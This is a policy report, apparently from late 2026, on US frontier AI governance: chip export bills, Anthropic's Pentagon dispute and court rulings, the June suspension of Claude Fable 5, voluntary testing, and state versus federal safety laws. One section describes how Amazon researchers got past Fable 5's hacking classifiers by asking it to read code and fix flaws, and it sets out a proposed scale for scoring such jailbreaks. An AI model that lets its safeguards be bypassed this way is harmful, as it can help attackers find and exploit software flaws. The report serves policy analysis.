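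- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking the location or inventory of exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and impose American controls on their companies after a period of negotiation.

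The first measure would write the administration's existing ban on Blackwell chips into law. It appears to still allow H200 sales, so it falls short of Anthropic's demand that no powerful chips be sold to China. The MATCH Act comes closer to what Amodei asked for on equipment, though negotiators softened it. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

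An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where Nvidia's processors are. That weakens the objection to tracking, though software run by the customer may be easier to evade than a mechanism built into the chip. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

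## Federal power in practice: military use, the Fable 5 suspension and government testing

The US government has also used export controls, its main tool for keeping chips from China, against an American developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for all users for nearly three weeks. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in March because it refused to allow two military uses of Claude. Congress had not said how the military may use AI or when the government may stop a model, so officials relied on older laws about exports and procurement.

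### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the dispute. It says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

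In a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon insisted in September on having the model for "all lawful uses". The company says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

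Amodei accepts the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but opposes its use for mass surveillance at home, which he thinks is incompatible with democracy. He also thinks the law is out of date. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. If an agency bought the phone locations of everyone in a city, human analysts would have time to study only a few people, but a model could work out where each resident worships, which doctor they see and which protests they attend. Much of this may be legal, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him.

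His objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. He supports the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, and he wrote that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. But he thinks today's models make too many mistakes to be trusted with the decision to fire. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, and says it did not accept. Anthropic could presumably drop this limit if models became reliable enough and the military had proper oversight, whereas better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

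### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon said it would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to force the company to lift its limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the label implies that Claude is a danger to national security and use of the Act implies that it is essential.

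Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the label on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He argued that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers, so a model they may not use for weapons work is a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary terms of service rather than its final offer to the Pentagon.

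A serious democratic argument supports the demand. Voters choose the president, Congress controls the military's budget, and courts can rule on whether its actions are legal, but nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He thinks a supplier may set limits on broad areas of use but not on operational decisions.

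That distinction is sometimes hard to maintain. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the commander may want the drone to choose its own target. Anthropic's limit would rule this out in advance for any drone that ran on Claude.

The Pentagon's argument is weaker where there is little law. Congress has not legislated on AI in national security, and the limits on autonomous weapons are mostly the Pentagon's own policies, which it could change on its own, as ASIS International noted. A contract for "any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon decide much of what is allowed. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules on weapons and surveillance.

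### The blacklisting

On 27 February President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI the same day. If the Pentagon kept to its stated condition, OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard that Anthropic had refused, and Google and xAI would have to accept it for any new contract. Amodei criticised the day's events in an internal post that leaked. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the post's tone but noted that OpenAI had later called the announcement of its own deal confusing.

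Hegseth had implied that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, set a narrower restriction. Anthropic read it to mean that an aircraft maker could not use Claude to design a fighter for the Pentagon but could still use it to design an airliner or run its payroll.

The Pentagon did not stop using Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Using Claude there would have been reckless if the military expected Anthropic to sabotage it. But the military may have had no replacement ready, and Amodei had offered to keep supplying Claude during the transition.

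### Two court rulings

The Pentagon had based the designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

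The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The case depended partly on the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate", which the majority read to cover anyone who arranges, operates or controls a product, whatever their motive. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and block work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges ruled this way even though they had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well.

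Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading better fits the ordinary idea of a supply chain risk, because a customer can plan around a restriction the supplier announces but not around hidden sabotage.

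The ruling matters to other developers because they also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic told the court that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. That may overstate the danger, since the Pentagon would still have to show that a company's restrictions threatened its work. But a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms could now be treated the same way as Anthropic.

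Open weights would remove the fear that persuaded the majority, because the developer could not change a model that the Pentagon had downloaded and ran on its own computers. The developer also could not enforce a ban on using it for surveillance or autonomous weapons, except perhaps by suing over the licence. A company that wants such limits therefore has another reason to keep its weights private.

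Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

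For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Anthropic's models. In June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group that included federal agencies, four months after Trump told all of them to stop using the company's products.

### June 2026, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. In the month before release, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards. The US government and UK AISI helped test the safeguards before release.

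On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned the White House that users might be able to get around the safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, The Decoder reported, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting at the White House.

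Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. The two sides describe the talks differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The Decoder instead says the 90-minute deadline came after the formal order, which arrived more than four hours after the call.

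Administration officials said they had asked Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily and work with them on a fix. They had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and believed they had proof. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

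Anthropic seems to have known roughly what the problem was before the order came. During the calls, it argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement that night, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. So officials may have described the problem without giving Anthropic enough evidence to check their account.

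Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. The company would now need government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

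Amodei and his colleagues spent much of the next two weeks negotiating in Washington. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

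Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The outlet also relayed unconfirmed claims from anonymous sources that officials had feared a China-linked group would use the bypass.

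### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had found a way to ask Fable 5 to look for software flaws without its classifiers blocking the request. On 12 June, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

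Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If these results are right, the government's order kept very little from attackers, who could have switched to Kimi K2.7 or another model the order did not cover.

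The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who called the government's response wildly disproportionate, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but outsiders cannot learn from it what Amazon's method could do. Officials say the NSA's review supported them, but the public has only their word for this.

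Officials had reason to be nervous, because Anthropic had said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely and had advertised the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from reaching the same abilities. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. But the danger Anthropic had described was Mythos-level hacking, so the important question was whether the bypass gave users that ability. Officials could have tested this by comparing Fable 5's answers with those of weaker models.

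Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for such cases, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, on four things:

- how much it lets a user do that existing tools do not;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

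By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on effort, since it seems to have needed little more than an ordinary request. A universal jailbreak would score high on the second criterion because it would open up a whole range of hacking abilities, but nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The scale would have given Anthropic and the White House something specific to argue about on 12 June, though they might still have disagreed about the scores.

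Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of the harmless requests that programmers make when writing or debugging code. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that the method only helped with routine defensive work, the classifier mainly made Fable 5 slightly less useful to defenders.

### Would a release veto have worked better?

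Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated the company's call for a legal power to block unsafe models but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic thought recalling models for flaws this small would stop almost every new release in the industry.

The suspension gives this argument some support. The government already had the power to take a model offline within hours, and it used that power without giving written reasons, publishing a standard or holding a hearing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the suspension as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A statute could at least have required officials to show Anthropic the evidence and explain why the flaw was serious enough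 to justify the suspension.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem because they restrict foreigners, and an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool too. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, that criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the country's best models from Britain.

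A veto that applied only before release would not have stopped Fable 5. The government had helped test the safeguards beforehand, and Amazon's warning came two days after the launch. The government would need the power to recall a released model, and to do it quickly if the danger is real. If the method had been a universal jailbreak that criminals were already using against hospitals, a judge who took two weeks to hear both sides would have been too slow. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few days while independent testers checked the evidence, and require a court order to extend the suspension.

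Critics of a veto can draw the opposite lesson. Senior officials acted within about a day on a finding that may have been trivial, against a company the administration was already fighting in court. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. Even if he is right, a new agency under the same president might make similar mistakes, and a formal power would make them easier to repeat. OpenAI's plan, which leaves release decisions with the developer, would not give officials that power. But neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's proposed regulator would protect a company from export controls unless Congress also limited the use of those controls on models.

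The Fable 5 suspension supports clear procedures more strongly than a government veto. It shows that the government can stop a closed model without a veto, but gives little evidence that officials can tell serious flaws from minor ones.

It also put Anthropic in an awkward position on open weights. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the company's case for itself in June was much the same as the July letter's case for open models. The arguments are similar, since Anthropic said a model should stay available because others could already do the same things, and developers also say this when they publish weights. But Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off in an evening and retrain its classifier before turning it back on, whereas Meta could not do either with downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open.

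### Voluntary testing after the June order

Ten days before the suspension, the administration had set out a more cooperative approach. Trump's executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which Anthropic dates to 2 June, includes a clearinghouse where federal agencies can handle information about software vulnerabilities. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself impose new duties on private companies, so model testing remained voluntary.

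Anthropic agreed to more of this testing once its models were back. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Some of this extended earlier work with CAISI, but the timing suggests the suspension led Anthropic to offer more. Bove noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch its products off.

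OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in response to the same pressure. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are also willing to give the government early access, but each company still decides when to release its models.

The administration had promised a framework for cyber testing by August. That month, as a voluntary scheme of some kind was taking shape, officials told developers that it would exclude open-weight models. The exemption is strange from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall open-weight models after release, while the government and developers can still restrict the models that the scheme would test.

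### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, signed the White House accord on internal monitoring, outside assessments and board oversight.

Although the accord is voluntary, it could be useful because a board that receives a critical report can't later claim ignorance, and directors may worry about lawsuits. But each company can decide how strict its controls are, the government can't sue a company that ignores its promises, and the terms don't require a company to delay a model that fails an assessment. Several signatories had already promised as much or more in their own safety frameworks, so they gave up little by signing.

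Trump said at the time that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The Force does not appear to have its own power to test a model or stop a release. Clayton could still matter if he influences how other departments use their powers.

These powers and promises differ mainly in what happens to a company that refuses:

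| Measure | What it asks of companies | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation upheld in September | Defence contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work | They risk losing that work |
| Supply chain designation struck down in August | The same | Nothing, while Judge Lin's ruling stands |
| Export controls, 12 to 30 June | Anthropic needed approval before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | It would have broken export law |
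| CAISI testing agreements | Developers give the government access before release | No legal penalty for declining |
| White House accord | Companies monitor themselves, hire outside assessors and report to their boards | No legal penalty |

The only binding measures were written for purposes other than AI safety, so a developer has more reason to fear an angry or alarmed official than a failed safety test. This gives companies an incentive to stay on good terms with the administration, which does not necessarily make their models safer.

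It also explains why Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted Congress to act in 2026, although they disagreed about the veto. Until Congress acts, the enforceable American rules written specifically for the catastrophic risks of frontier models come from the states.

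## State laws and federal preemption

The three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Much of the technology industry wants one national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules. The strength of that complaint depends on how much the state laws differ.

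### How far the state laws agree

The three laws differ little on the basics. The sponsors of the main federal bill want to override them, but describe them as "closely related" in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Other legislators have proposed similar rules. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, a bill for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A federal draft released in June 2026 used the same revenue threshold and reporting deadline.

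Developers can comply with different reporting deadlines fairly easily. If one state allows 15 days and another allows three, a developer can send every report within three. Conflicting requirements are much harder to meet. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real problem, but it has nothing to do with frontier safety, and the main federal bill would leave age verification to the states.

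CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only three states have passed frontier safety laws, so the count is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers.

Audits could become a more serious problem if every state approved its own auditors. A developer might then have to pay several firms to check the same safety framework, and few firms are qualified to do it. In September OpenAI backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, and it endorsed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 would set up a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

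### From the moratorium to the June draft

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws with a blanket ten-year moratorium, which they added to a large budget bill in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

In November 2025 President Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defence bill or pass it separately. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering it, but this attempt also failed. The advocacy group Public Citizen had objected that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

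Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also denied part of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme to any state whose AI rules officials considered "onerous". Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not itself claim to repeal any, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still discourage state legislatures from regulating AI.

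A White House letter may have been enough to stop an AI bill in Utah. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by more than two to one, so his support for AI rules did not stop him from winning over the party's voters.

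In March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation, although Colorado had already replaced that act in May. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

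On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that offered defenders of state laws binding federal duties in exchange for preemption. States would lose the power to regulate how developers build AI models but could still regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years. Both the freeze on state laws and the federal transparency and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

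Trahan's office confirmed that the freeze would have extended beyond frontier safety to AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging in court, and to parts of a California law on watermarking AI content. The office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that critics saw little difference between federalizing the laws and eliminating them.

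Labour unions, consumer groups and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the draft. The lawmakers warned that the industry would use the freeze in court against other state laws. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the draft was the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that passing it would do more harm than good.

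### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier safety part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It has three tiers, and each adds duties to the one below:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
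| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

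The yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The verification organisation judges whether the framework is good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, because there is no standard way to weigh cheaper software against a small chance of a pandemic. The developer chooses and pays the verification organisation, but the organisation can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected and it gave no warning.

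The 72-hour deadline replaced the June draft's 15 days. The bill also counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill gives the government more power to stop a model than OpenAI's blueprint does. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

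Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to ask a judge before blocking anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first, and courts can review the decision only after a final order, except for constitutional claims.

No federal official could use another law to restrict a model on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have given Anthropic a better process in the Fable 5 dispute, but only if officials had cited that kind of risk. They could have cited a lesser security risk and used export controls anyway.

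The preemption clause in Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires a summary of training data, written mainly for artists and consumers, rather than a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

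Section 9 is much narrower than the June freeze, but it is harsher on the states in two ways. One is that it has no expiry date. At the December debate, Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption clause, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributed the clause to the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection applies even more strongly to Section 9, since it never expires.

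Section 9 also protects more companies from state law than the rest of the bill regulates. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. Suppose a company used distillation and a tenth of that computing power to build a model that was good at designing viruses. The bill would not require the company to publish a safety report, and a state could not require one either. The Commerce Department could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

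Another weakness is that the bill could override state laws before its own requirements apply. Section 9, the preemption clause, has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The verification duty would begin even later, up to a year after the first organisation got its licence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

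### One audit rule, three outcomes

Suppose a developer has earned $2 billion and spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. It is in the middle tier, so federal law requires one independent audit a year. A state where it does business requires the same audit every six months.

If Congress chose full preemption, the state could no longer enforce this rule or its other frontier safety rules, and the company would need one audit a year.

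Section 9(b) would have the same effect on the audit rule, because outside auditing is one of the three areas it covers. The state could still require the company to have a tested way to shut down an escaped AI agent, but it could not make the company prove to an outside auditor that the method worked. The state might also argue that its audit rule was not a "new" obligation because it was already in force. The sponsors' summary weakens that argument, since it names three existing state laws as the clause's targets.

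Under a federal floor, the company would need two audits a year. It could probably use one of them to satisfy both governments if the auditor met both sets of standards. If a state required an audit only every two years, the federal rule would apply instead.

The outline Trahan published on 19 November would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. This would also prevent a gap before a federal duty begins, because a state law already in force is more protective than a duty that is not. But the test could be difficult to apply to a state law that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. If a state required audits every six months but let developers own shares in their auditors, which the federal bill forbids, a court might keep the state's schedule and apply the federal rule on ownership. Or it might compare the two laws as a whole and decide which feature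 matters more. Trahan has not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast listed the question of who decides what counts as "more protective" among the points to watch.

This example matters less for the very largest companies, because federal law would already require them to get a verifier's report every six months.

### What the companies backed

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they supported all three state laws, but OpenAI's support is harder to date than Anthropic's. Lehane listed the three laws in September 2026 without saying when or how OpenAI had supported them. In March 2025 OpenAI was still asking the White House for relief from state rules. That request does not show that OpenAI opposed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but its support either came later or coincided with the request.

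| Date | Measure | Company position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Federal relief from state AI rules | OpenAI asked for it | Insurance Journal |
| 2025 | Federal preemption of state frontier rules | Google asked for it | TechTarget |
| 2025 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic supported both | Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | SB 315 | Anthropic supported it | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Two trade groups supported it | Hendrix |
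| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No frontier developer on the sponsor's list of supporters | Lori Trahan's office |
| 9 September 2026 | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | OpenAI said it had supported all three | Lehane |
| 9 September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI endorsed both | Lehane |
| October 2026 | Federal override of the three state laws | Anthropic proposed it in a draft bill | Hashim |
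| 30 November 2026 | A federal minimum that states may exceed | Amodei supported it | InfoCom |

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI are absent from the rows for the three state laws, but they may have taken positions in private letters or through trade groups. The two groups that supported the June draft were the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Their support does not commit any individual member.

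The FRONTIER Act's early supporters were mostly think tanks and AI safety groups, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, later endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revision but still objected to its preemption and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

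In September, OpenAI endorsed no federal bill but promised to support serious ones even if it would have designed them differently. It did not say whether that support extends to the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model. Anthropic favoured a conditional federal override of state laws in June and a broader override in October. On 30 November, 11 days after Trahan's outline, it shifted to favouring a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

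Anthropic and OpenAI now take the same side on state frontier laws. Their federal proposals on liability are also similar, though Anthropic's June framework is more explicit about preserving claims under state law. They disagree more about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

### One national rule or many

The best argument for a national rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. Fiefia accepts part of this argument. He wants states to keep control of matters like fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but would make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines. One national system would also make better use of the few people who can audit a frontier developer. A federal floor that states could exceed would not provide a single rule, because developers would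 have to follow the strictest state on each point, and one state's legislature could in effect set policy for the whole country.

Schruers argued that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states. That may be true of AI laws in general, but frontier laws put their main duties on large developers.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA supplied those assumptions itself. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Section 9 would displace only a few of them, so it would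 save much less even if Wagener were right.

One argument for state authority is that Congress has considered preemption repeatedly since 2025 but has not passed a frontier safety law, while three states have. Another is that states can try different rules and change them as the technology changes, and federal legislators can copy what works. Butler suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts would then resolve any direct contradictions under ordinary conflict preemption, which already sets aside a state law when nobody can obey both it and a federal one.

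The argument for state laws is stronger while the federal system does not exist, and the argument for a single national rule is strongest on audits. Congress could address much of both arguments by setting minimum requirements and making states accept reports from federally licensed auditors. A state could still ask for more frequent audits or extra tests, but it could not make a developer hire a second firm to repeat the same work.

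### After the midterms

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. The election changed the negotiations. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement.

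She will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump, whose administration wants a light national standard in place of state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described bipartisan interest in frontier safety but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain. None of the three speakers at the December debate expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

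States may move sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah. Developers will have little extra to do if the new laws copy the existing three, but the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws will become much more convincing if each state writes its own audit rules.

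## Business interests, political spending and beliefs as explanations

What a company sells explains most of its position on open weights and chip exports, but less of its position on testing and federal law. On those two issues, three other influences may matter as much: the investors, suppliers and customers the company depends on, the beliefs of its founders and staff, and the incidents of 2026.

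### How the companies earn their money

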